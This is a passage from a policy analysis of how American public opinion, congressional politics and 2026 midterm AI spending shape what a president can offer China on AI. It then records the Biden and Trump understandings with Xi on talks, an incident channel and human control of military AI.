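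Sales were the only thing the United States would get in return in any of these questions. The Council's findings on tariffs show how much this matters. In its 2026 polling with NPR and Ipsos, 74 percent of Republicans wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, but 70 percent supported a deal that would lower them if China bought more American farm products. If the same people answered both questions, at least 44 percent of Republicans held both views. They apparently see tariffs as something to give up in exchange for the right concessions.

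Some opponents of chip sales might accept them in exchange for a Chinese concession, such as letting American inspectors into China's AI laboratories. Others would refuse any such deal because a chip sale, unlike a tariff cut, can't be reversed once the chips reach China. Existing polls don't distinguish between the two groups.

### Support by kind of offer

The table sets the closest question beside each kind of offer. Several of the matches are loose.

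| Kind of offer | Closest question | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks | Friendly cooperation with China, or limiting its power (Kafura, July 2026) | 57% | 40% |
| Incident alerts | None known | | |
| Exchange of testing and safety methods | Shared AI safety standards with other countries (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 55% | 26% |
| Mutual limits | Treaty banning autonomous weapons, with an enforcing agency (Program for Public Consultation, summer 2025) | 74% | Not published |
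| Mutual limits | Trump negotiating an AI agreement on American terms, Republicans only (ARI, May 2026) | 77% | 9% |
| Sharing know-how | US companies sharing AI research with Chinese companies (YouGov, May 2026) | 10% | 53% |
| Sharing models and other AI technology | Export controls on AI for China and other adversaries; "accept" means opposing them (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 16% | 64% |
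| Sharing chips | Selling China at least the less advanced AI chips (American Compass, May 2026) | 42% | 58% |
| Joint control | None known | | |

Support falls only when China would receive American technology. Mutual limits poll at least as well as talks, although they would bind the United States far more. The differences among the upper rows are too small, and the questions too different, to show that Americans prefer limits to talks. The ARI figure in particular deserves little weight.

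The gap between support for limits and support for sharing is harder to explain away. Pollsters with different aims and methods all found majorities against sharing, while the best-informed respondents, those in the Maryland survey, strongly favored a limit. The two views are also consistent, because a limit takes the same thing away from both countries, while a shared chip adds to what China has. A voter who thinks of AI as dangerous, or as a race, can therefore accept a limit and oppose sharing.

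Selling chips to China got more support in these polls than sharing AI research, which is odd if people judge an offer by how much it would help China. The most likely cause is the wording of the questions. American Compass offered a compromise on chips and gave a commercial reason for selling them. YouGov gave no reason for sharing research, and more than a third of its respondents answered neither yes nor no.

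### What nobody has asked

The largest gap in the polling is on joint control. Pollsters seem never to have asked Americans in a national poll whether they would let a US–Chinese institution govern the most powerful AI systems. The opposition to sharing AI research suggests they would dislike the idea, since such an institution could hardly work without sharing research. The 74 percent who accepted an international agency for autonomous weapons are only weak evidence that Americans would accept joint control, because that agency would enforce a ban and would not build anything.

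Voters' views on incident alerts are easier to guess. Sagatelova and Guha report that voters told Third Way their greatest worries about relations with China were cyberattacks and economic dependence. A warning system for attacks by runaway AI agents would directly address the first worry and give away very little.

Most of the specific questions on AI also come from organizations that advocate particular policies. ARI and the AI Policy Institute want stronger safeguards, and American Compass wants to stop chip sales. Independent polls found similar results on exports, so those findings are fairly reliable, but there is no independent poll to compare with ARI's result on negotiations. The AI Policy Institute, the Program for Public Consultation and YouGov used panels that people join voluntarily, while the Council's surveys with Ipsos use a randomly recruited panel.

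Finally, many respondents know little about AI or US relations with China. In July 2026, 40 percent of Americans told the Council that they didn't know enough about AI to weigh its risks and benefits (El Baz and Bach, 2026, *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks*). Only 42 percent were following news about relations with China at least somewhat closely in spring 2026 (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*). Neither ARI nor the AI Policy Institute told people how anyone would check that China was complying, or what an agreement would cost. Distrust could matter a great deal once people heard these details, since 70 percent of those surveyed for American Compass believed that the Communist Party controls both China's private companies and its military, so that helping one can help the other.

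## How public opinion limits, or frees, a president

Public opinion limits a president's offers to China only if it changes what he or members of Congress do. Whether it does depends more on how much people care about an offer, and on what politicians think the public wants, than on how many people oppose it.

### From an opinion to a constraint

The most obvious constraint is that voters can punish a president at elections. A president loses votes over an AI agreement only if people hear of it, dislike it, blame him or his party, and care enough to vote differently. People hardly hear of many foreign agreements. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. A majority of Americans supported the treaty, but 52 percent had heard only a little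 about it and 31 percent nothing at all.

Even voters who know about an agreement may not act on it. Someone who opposes sharing AI research with China but chooses her senator based on gas prices puts no pressure on politicians over the issue. Trump also can't run again, so voters could punish only other Republicans. The next national election isn't until November 2028.

Attack ads can work even if voters have never heard of the agreement, because voters can learn about it from the ad. An ad needs a sponsor with money and a decision that sounds bad in thirty seconds. "She voted to give China our AI chips" is easy to put in an ad. A vote on when the two governments should warn each other of AI accidents is much harder to attack. A member of Congress who expects an ad may vote against the agreement to avoid it, so ads can influence votes without ever running.

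Politicians also act on what they believe voters want, even if voters do nothing. A mistaken belief can therefore stop an offer as effectively as a correct one.

Presidents can also shape public opinion. People who know little about a subject often adopt the position of a politician or party they trust, which political scientists call following an elite cue. A president whose voters do this is less constrained by their current opinions. Republican support for cooperating with China rose by ten points in the year Trump sought better relations, which looks like an example of cue-following, although polls taken a year apart can't prove it.

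But voters don't follow a president on every issue. Trump backed data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, yet most Republicans said in exit polls that they didn't want one nearby, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A president probably has more influence over what his supporters think of an exchange of testing methods with Beijing, because they can't judge it for themselves as easily as a building in their town or a higher electricity bill.

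### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians can badly misjudge the views of the people they represent. In a 2018 study, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared what 3,765 American politicians believed about opinion in their districts with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they really were, which Broockman and Skovron attributed to conservative citizens contacting politicians more often. The study covered domestic issues, but politicians could similarly overestimate how hawkish their constituents are on China if they hear mostly from hawkish constituents and lobbyists.

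In *Misreading the Public* (1999), Steven Kull and I. M. Destler found that many policymakers in Washington thought Americans wanted to withdraw from the world, while polls showed majority support for the United Nations and peacekeeping. In *The Foreign Policy Disconnect* (2006), Benjamin Page and Marshall Bouton compared decades of surveys of leaders and the public and found that the two often disagreed. For example, ordinary Americans cared much more than leaders did about protecting American jobs.

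However, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared experiments on leaders and the public, and found that both groups responded to new information in similar ways. This makes it more reasonable to use experiments on ordinary people as a rough guide to how officials would react, even though the two groups start from different opinions.

On AI, voters and politicians emphasize different things. In March, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported that more respondents supported AI guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Jones saw a disconnect between voters and people in power, who often justify AI policy by competition with China. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that wants copyright protection from AI companies, sponsored the survey, but independent pollsters found much the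 same priorities. None of these polls asked politicians what they thought voters wanted. A member of Congress who talks constantly about China may know that voters rank it low and still think it matters most.

### Arguments about an arms race

A president who wanted to change public opinion would need arguments that work. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested several on a sample of 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles, assigned at random:

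- A nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a National Security Council official.
- An article on the risk of war said the race could lead to a catastrophic one, and quoted Elon Musk.
- An article on common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that might make the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example through joint research and common safety standards, even if that means giving up some American advantages.

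On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only -0.05, so a person's view of one barely predicted their view of the other. This fits the later polls in which people wanted both to lead in AI and to slow it down.

The articles changed opinions very little. Only the one with Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing support for military investment without raising support for cooperation. The nationalist article didn't make people less willing to cooperate, which is mildly encouraging for a president who expects opponents to use the same argument. But everyone, including the control group, had already read about the arms race, so the experiment could measure only what a nationalist article added to that framing.

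Zhang and Dafoe report the effect of Musk's warning as 27 percent. Respondents chose a point on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, so this does not mean that 27 in every 100 people changed sides. The figure probably means 0.27 points on a five-step scale, in which case the average person would have moved about a quarter of a step. Musk's article had an effect and Hawking's did not, but the difference is hard to explain because both the speaker and the message varied.

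The same survey asked Americans in 2018 how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on particular AI problems. The average answers ranged from 40 percent for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48 percent for making AI systems follow human values.

### Why a hawk may pay less

The common saying "only Nixon could go to China" refers to Richard Nixon's 1972 visit to Beijing. Nixon had built his career on opposing communism, so voters trusted him not to give too much away. A leader known for preferring accommodation would have looked naive for making the same trip.

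In a series of survey experiments, Mattes and Weeks (2019, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*) found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy. Voters had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they took the gesture as a sign that the hawk was a moderate. The hawk kept this advantage whether the effort succeeded or failed.

Kreps and colleagues argue that a dove can also win approval for an arms treaty but has to give legislators more in return, usually more spending on weapons that the treaty doesn't cover. They call this extra concession a "ratification premium." They base this on a mathematical model of how legislators approve an arms treaty, which they compared with four real treaties, rather than on a survey experiment.

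In the model, the president knows whether the rival will keep its promises, and most legislators don't. A few legislators who specialize in defense know as much as the president does. Everyone values two things, resources left for civilian use and the country's military strength relative to the rival. Hawks give more weight to strength. For a country that devotes a share *m* of its resources to the military, while its rival devotes a share *n*, the value of the situation is:

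(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *n*)

The number *g* measures how hawkish the person is.

### The same agreement from a hawk and from a dove

An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose the United States and China each devote 20 percent of their computing power to military AI, and a treaty would cut both to 15 percent. If China complies, their relative strength stays the same and each side frees 5 percent of its computing power for other uses, so everyone, hawk or dove, gains 0.05.

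If China cheats and stays at 20 percent, the American share of the two countries' combined military effort falls from 50 percent to about 43 percent. A hawk with a *g* of 1 loses 0.021, but a dove with a *g* of 0.5 still gains 0.014, because he wanted to move computing power out of military work anyway. So the hawk will sign only if he knows that China will comply, while the dove will sign either way.

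The deciding vote belongs to a hawkish senator from the other party. Her *g* is also 1, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that China will comply. Denying the president a victory is worth 0.03 to her, so she will vote yes only if she expects to gain more than that.

| President | Endorsement by an informed hawk in the senator's party | Senator's expected gain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | No | 0.050 | Yes |
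| Hawk | Yes | 0.050 | Yes |
| Dove | No | 0.014 | No |
| Dove | Yes | 0.050 | Yes |

The senator can infer from a hawkish president's signature that China will comply with the treaty, so the president doesn't need an endorsement. She can't infer this from a dovish president's signature, so she has to average a gain of 0.05 and a loss of 0.021, and the result is too small to win her vote. If a well-informed hawk in her own party endorses the treaty, she learns that China will comply.

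Such an endorser may want something in return. Suppose he values a defeat for the president at 0.06 and a sound treaty at only 0.05. He will then reject the treaty unless the president also offers him something worth more than 0.01, such as a weapons program he likes. He would want more than 0.08 to endorse a treaty that China was going to break, and a dovish president would gain too little from that treaty to offer so much. The senator can therefore believe the endorsement even if she knows the president gave him something for it.

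Arms control history roughly follows this pattern. Richard Nixon had no trouble getting approval for his strategic arms agreements with the Soviet Union, and neither did George W. Bush for his 2002 treaty with Russia. Barack Obama won approval for New START by agreeing to a major modernization of American nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain for SALT II by offering more defense spending, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy, and approval came to require more concessions than he could offer.

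Four treaties are a small sample, and in these cases the hawks were Republicans and the doves were Democrats. Republican senators may have demanded concessions from Obama because they distrusted his judgment on weapons, or simply because he was a Democrat. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the two motives may look the same from the outside.

### How far arms control resembles AI

Part of the dove's problem applies directly to AI. A president who already wanted to regulate American AI companies would gain from a mutual limit even if China cheated, so his signing one would be little evidence that China could be trusted. Accepting the same limit would be much stronger evidence if he wanted American companies to go as fast as possible. So public pressure to slow AI down could make a president more willing to offer a limit, but less convincing to a hawkish senator when he did.

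It is harder to say who counts as a hawk on AI than on nuclear arms, where Republicans have generally been more hawkish than Democrats. Trump talks about winning a race with China but let Nvidia sell chips to China, while Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants to ban those sales. Whatever his party, a president who had cut off chip exports might find it easier to defend a safety agreement than one who had allowed them.

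A president also knows less about AI than about nuclear weapons. Spy satellites can count missile silos, but the company that built an AI model often has the best information on what it can do. Senators who want an independent opinion might turn to government testers or to the heads of AI companies, but the companies would have a financial interest in the answer.

Some members of Congress are specializing in AI. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Lau and colleagues report already has more than two dozen members. But House members don't vote on treaties, and in the model an endorsement from a dove adds little, because a dove might favor a bad agreement too. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the chip restrictions, would be a more persuasive endorser than someone who already wants AI to slow down.

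A president could also offer Banks tighter chip controls, instead of buying missiles, in return for supporting an exchange of safety tests. That would cost the Treasury little, and most voters favor such controls. But Beijing condemns them and might refuse to sign an agreement if the president had won support for it at home by adding another restriction on China.

The model leaves out a further obstacle, the military. Kreps and colleagues think a nuclear treaty can't pass without the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, and may not pass even with it. A limit on military AI would probably need their support too.

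### What a president has already said

Presidents partly determine how much a compromise will hurt them politically, because voters may punish a leader who takes a firm public position and then abandons it. Political scientists call this loss of approval an audience cost. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) randomly assigned respondents to every possible outcome of a standard model of an international crisis and measured their approval of the president. They found that a president could control the size of audience costs before any fighting began, and that approval was highest when the other country made a concession.

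The fairness of a settlement also affects a leader's approval. *A Preference for War* (Gottfried and Trager, 2016), another experiment on a large national sample, found that leaders have less incentive to accept terms that seem imposed on them. Aggressive speeches can persuade an adversary that a threat is serious, but they also make it harder for the adversary to compromise.

Both experiments concerned crises that could end in war, so the effects they found may be weaker for a technical agreement. They still suggest that a president who has promised to "win" AI will find it easier to announce a Chinese concession than something both countries share. The agreement that 77 percent of Republicans backed in ARI's poll was a concession of this kind. But Xi has an audience too, and he can't easily sign a deal that the White House presents as his defeat.

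### AI in the 2026 campaign

The November 2026 election was the first in which AI clearly mattered to a large number of voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin, 2026) reports that in an NBC News exit poll, 23 percent said data centers were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Other reports say the question covered AI and data centers together. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data center in their community. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

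Voters also acted on this directly where they could. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* (2026) cites a count of 41 local measures to restrict data centers in ten states. The industry's side won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota.

The effect of the data center issue on who won seats in Congress is less certain. People readily call an issue important when a pollster names it, and in Nazzaro and Frazin's account the economy, gas prices, corruption and the state of democracy still came first. CBS News likewise found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. It also reported that most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but about three-quarters of all voters were opponents, so this is roughly what we would expect in any year that Democrats won. Most Republicans who opposed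 the centers still voted Republican, so even a strong opinion about a local issue often did not change how people voted.

Candidates behaved as though the issue could change votes. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found about $60 million worth of Democratic ads on AI or the accountability of technology companies in 136 races for Congress or governor, compared with two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group, which campaigns against the technology companies and wants Democrats to keep doing so, argues that more than 130 campaigns would not have spent money on a message that failed in their own polling. The spending is decent evidence of what the campaigns believed, although campaigns also copy one another.

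Most of these ads linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Others were about dangerous AI, protecting children, or the use of AI to deny people health care. Gina Hinojosa promised to halt data center construction in Texas and won the governor's race. Her opponent, Greg Abbott, had called Texas a future center of AI development, but during the campaign he said the state would stop issuing data center permits, evidently because he thought voters wanted that.

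### How AI money used the China argument

The companies' allies had more than enough money for attack ads. They worked through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million and gets much of its money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants light federal rules to replace state ones. Its main rival, Public First, gets money from Anthropic and wants stricter regulation. It says it spent more than $63 million.

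Leading the Future found China a convenient theme but used it unevenly. Texas Public Radio's *AI-aligned super PACs are pouring millions into Texas congressional races* (2026) describes an ad that praised Chris Gober, a Republican candidate, for supporting technology investment in Texas to "defeat China." The ad, on which the group's Republican arm spent about $372,000, never mentioned AI and mostly presented Gober as a loyal supporter of Trump. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and noted that the network's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams of Utah for fighting Trump's movement. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that ads for other candidates were about drug companies or local jobs.

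The China argument was much more prominent outside the candidates' races. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, asked people to help the country's AI industry "beat China" by giving their contact details. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* estimates that its sign-up ads had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by early March and had been viewed 10 to 12 million times. The nonprofit then presented more than 500,000 sign-ups as a grassroots movement.

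It also paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, relaying WIRED's reporting, says the campaign began with cheerful posts about American AI and then moved to warnings about China. The Russian outlet The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* reports a price of $5,000 for a TikTok video. In the suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China is trying to overtake the United States, and she worries that China could get her children's data and take American jobs. OpenAI said it had not funded or supported either Build American AI or Leading the Future.

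The script doesn't rely on China alone, apparently because its writer thought parents would care about a Chinese lead only if it affected their children and their jobs. Some influencers turned the work down because they were uncomfortable with the emphasis on China.

Another group, Innovation Council Action, made the AI race against China its main message. Its leader, Taylor Budowich, told Fox that America would win the race, "period." David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, backs the group, which planned to spend at least $100 million on candidates who support the president's AI policies, according to Futurism's *Groups Set Up to Shill AI and Data Centers*. Because the group's purpose is to support Trump, it is unlikely to run ads against an agreement he signs. It would have no such reason to hold back if a Democratic president signed the same agreement, so a Republican would have another advantage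 besides a reputation as a hawk.

Not all industry-funded messaging is hostile to China. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from an advocacy group critical of AI companies, reports that more than 80 influencers on X were probably paid to promote articles favorable to the industry, some of which defended selling chips to China.

### Whether members should fear the money

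The super PACs have a mixed record. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a Leading the Future group spent $877,000 supporting his opponent. He told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed." The Leading the Future network also spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. An early ad against him warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules," according to WKAR's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

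*So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation, 2026) reports that Sacha Haworth, who runs Tech Oversight Project, thinks the ads were meant to frighten members of Congress away from AI safety altogether. Bores's defeat could have had that effect even if the ads didn't cause him to lose.

The general election made the threat less convincing. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats in Congress, but many were certain to win anyway. White (2026) looked only at competitive races in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* and found that the side AI and cryptocurrency groups supported had lost nine of the first twelve decided. Her figures don't separate the two industries. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that a bipartisan backlash had led AI groups to change tactics by late October.

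Winners didn't necessarily adopt their sponsors' views. Byron Donalds, elected governor of Florida with more than $2 million in ads from Leading the Future, supported state AI regulation. McAdams also called for federal guardrails after winning. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, predicted that members of Congress would fear angry voters more than industry spending, according to a syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried. Bores went further and called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Both men have an interest in saying so, but the local votes on data centers support them.

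### China, or jobs and data centers

The evidence from the campaign suggests that jobs, electricity bills and data centers mattered most, with concern about AI's dangers some way behind. None of these results measures how many votes the China argument changed. But well-funded groups with strong reasons to use that argument often chose other subjects in their election campaigns, and candidates on the winning side ran ads about data centers in both Ohio and Texas.

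Concern about AI safety is harder to separate from voters' other worries about AI. A voter who says AI will do more harm than good may be thinking of an AI system that escapes control, or of her son's job. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers had come to represent several fears, including lost work, higher energy prices and corruption. Jon Ossoff did mention extinction in his victory speech after winning his Senate race in Georgia, accusing technology executives of building bunkers while they warned of it.

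Voters who want fewer data centers have made it riskier for members of Congress to oppose AI rules at home, and incident alerts and limits on development depend on such rules. These voters haven't asked for an agreement with Beijing, but they have given a president a way to argue for a mutual limit. Companies say the United States has to keep building because China will, and that argument would be weaker if China accepted a limit that inspectors could check.

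A shipment of chips to China would be much harder to defend in a campaign. Democrats could attack it for helping the technology companies they ran against in 2026, and Republicans could attack it for helping the Chinese military they warn about. An opponent could explain the issue in a single sentence.

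## What presidents have offered China on AI, and how Congress responded

Joe Biden and Donald Trump have both reached understandings with Xi Jinping about AI, and none has needed a vote in Congress. Most were agreements to talk. Two set limits on the use of AI in military decisions, but neither included a way to check that the other side complied.

| Date | Understanding | Form | Kind of offer |
|---|---|---|---|
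| November 2023 | Hold government talks on AI risks | Summit statements | Talks |
| May 2024 | Exchange views in Geneva | One meeting | Talks |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Summit statements | Mutual limit |
| May 2026 | Begin new talks | Public announcements | Talks |
| September 2026 | Hold a continuing dialogue and set up an incident channel | A separate summary from each government | Talks and incident alerts |
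| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | The US Treasury Secretary's account in an interview | Mutual limit |

### Biden's talks and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Officials did so in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round of talks while Biden was president, although Congress had passed no law against one.

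In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington gave up very little by agreeing, because the Pentagon had adopted the same policy for American weapons in 2022. The agreement added Xi's public support for that position.

Members of both parties had already proposed a similar US law. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Representative Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced a bill to stop any autonomous system from launching a nuclear weapon without human control. It didn't pass, but Biden had little reason to expect an outcry in Congress when he and Xi agreed on the same principle.

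### Trump's plan for talks

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to begin talks on AI between their governments. Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the subject on CNBC as "best practices" for keeping advanced models away from nonstate actors. Beijing confirmed a formal dialogue on improving the governance of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Bessent's description is narrower than Beijing's, because governance could include rules for the companies that build AI.

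The two governments also set up boards to manage trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* infers from the phrase "non-sensitive goods" that the trade board would not cover AI, advanced chips or export controls. Keeping AI out of trade negotiations protects the AI talks from tariff disputes, but it also makes it harder to offer Beijing trade concessions in exchange for a promise on AI.

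Semafor asked three senators about the plan, and their answers didn't follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported it. He wanted "some kind of international agreement" and thought AI would threaten China's culture just as it threatens America's. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former State Department officer, was "not opposed" but wanted to see the details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, saw no path to cooperation yet and expected the talks to involve theft of intellectual property.

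Blumenthal's objection applies better to exchanging technical material than to talks between diplomats, who don't need to share code. American companies were already guarding against what he feared. Anthropic, for example, had refused to give a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, according to a New York Times report cited by Semafor.

Many in China were just as suspicious. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They expected the Trump administration to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks.

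The talks took about four months to arrange, and no one in Congress had the power to delay them. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials hoped to meet before Xi came to Washington on September 24. A week before the visit, Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said such a meeting appeared "entirely unlikely." But on the day of the summit, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York earlier that week.

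### What members asked for before the September summit

House Republicans and Democrats gave the administration different advice on September 18. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, urged Trump to take a tough line with Xi. He warned against concessions and wanted tighter technology restrictions and consequences for China's alleged support for Iran (*Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi*, Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

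The same day, 29 House Democrats wrote to Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio to ask for sustained talks. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the letter. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) lists four aims:

- shared standards and red lines for AI safety
- a standing crisis channel for AI emergencies and unusual events
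- action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties
- a dialogue on safety between American and Chinese researchers

Moolenaar and the Democrats disagreed less than it might seem. None of the four aims involves loosening chip controls or giving China an American model, so an administration could pursue most of them without making the kind of concession he warned about. They are most likely to disagree about the dialogue between researchers, because Moolenaar has spent much of his time as chairman trying to cut American universities' ties with Chinese ones.

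Roughly one in seven House Democrats signed. The signers included Don Beyer and George Whitesides, who later helped found the House's AI safety caucus, and Brad Sherman and Debbie Wasserman Schultz, who have served in the House for decades. One signer, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represented the District of Columbia and had no vote on the House floor.

Five days later, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked for more in a letter to Trump about the summit. *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, says they requested a formal agreement on guardrails and global standards for the most advanced models. The passages it quotes are a little softer. In them, the senators ask for discussions about testing, oversight and human control of autonomous systems, and for technical means of verifying whatever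 the two countries agree to.

Such an agreement would limit both countries and include a way to check compliance, which is far more than the administration was planning. It is also the kind of agreement most likely to need the Senate's consent. The 17 senators who signed are about a quarter of the 67 needed if every senator votes, though some who didn't sign may also be in favor.

### The incident channel and the Super Intelligence Dialogue

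Trump's public statements gave little sign that he was about to make China an offer on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is," and added that China's position was the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Xi's statement beside him a few hours later that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

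By then Bessent had proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had also asked the UN Security Council for an alert system, but he wanted countries to first make small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify them. Bessent's proposal left out both the ban and the verification.

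Each government published its own account after the summit. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of the technology, to meet again by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the same dialogue and channel, judging by the summary in KBC's *China, US forge eight-point consensus after Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

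The US and Chinese accounts agree on substance but use different names for the technology. The White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text refers to a dialogue on AI. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also stressed the need to prevent AI's "misuse and abuse," according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026).

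The Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit* reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI and stop guarding against each other. This sounds like a polite request to loosen chip controls, which Roytburg lists among Xi's main requests that week. Neither government announced a loosening of chip controls as part of the AI arrangements.

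CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough, although analysts valued the new working groups. A fact sheet is not binding, so either president can let the channel lapse without breaking international law. Berkowitz points out that neither side had explained which incidents would call for a warning or what it would contain. An American official who learned of a runaway AI agent would have to decide for himself whether to call Beijing.

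The House Democrats got a crisis channel within about a week of asking for one. Their letter probably wasn't the reason, since Bessent brought the idea to his meetings with Chinese officials that same weekend. The published summaries don't include shared standards or a dialogue between researchers, so the letter didn't expand the offer much either. It did give Trump some evidence that Democrats wouldn't attack him for making the offer.

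After the election James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called continued talks necessary. He said the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its water authorities "any more than we do" (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Because his argument doesn't depend on trusting Beijing, it is easier to defend to hawkish members than an appeal to friendship.

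### The understanding reached in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations before the next summit by saying in a speech on November 10 that the dialogue in Shenzhen would probably include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go beyond talks and alerts to sharing safety methods.

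Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions."

These promises differ in that a drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first but might not break the second, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action. TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major, how much human involvement is enough, and how to monitor compliance. The Czech news site Centrum.cz asks in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike.

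No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account commits both countries to preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but doesn't mention limits on military systems. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes similar words from the state news agency Xinhua, which attributes them to Xi. The main evidence for the military promise is therefore Bessent's statement, and the promise is less formal than Biden's narrower statement on nuclear weapons.

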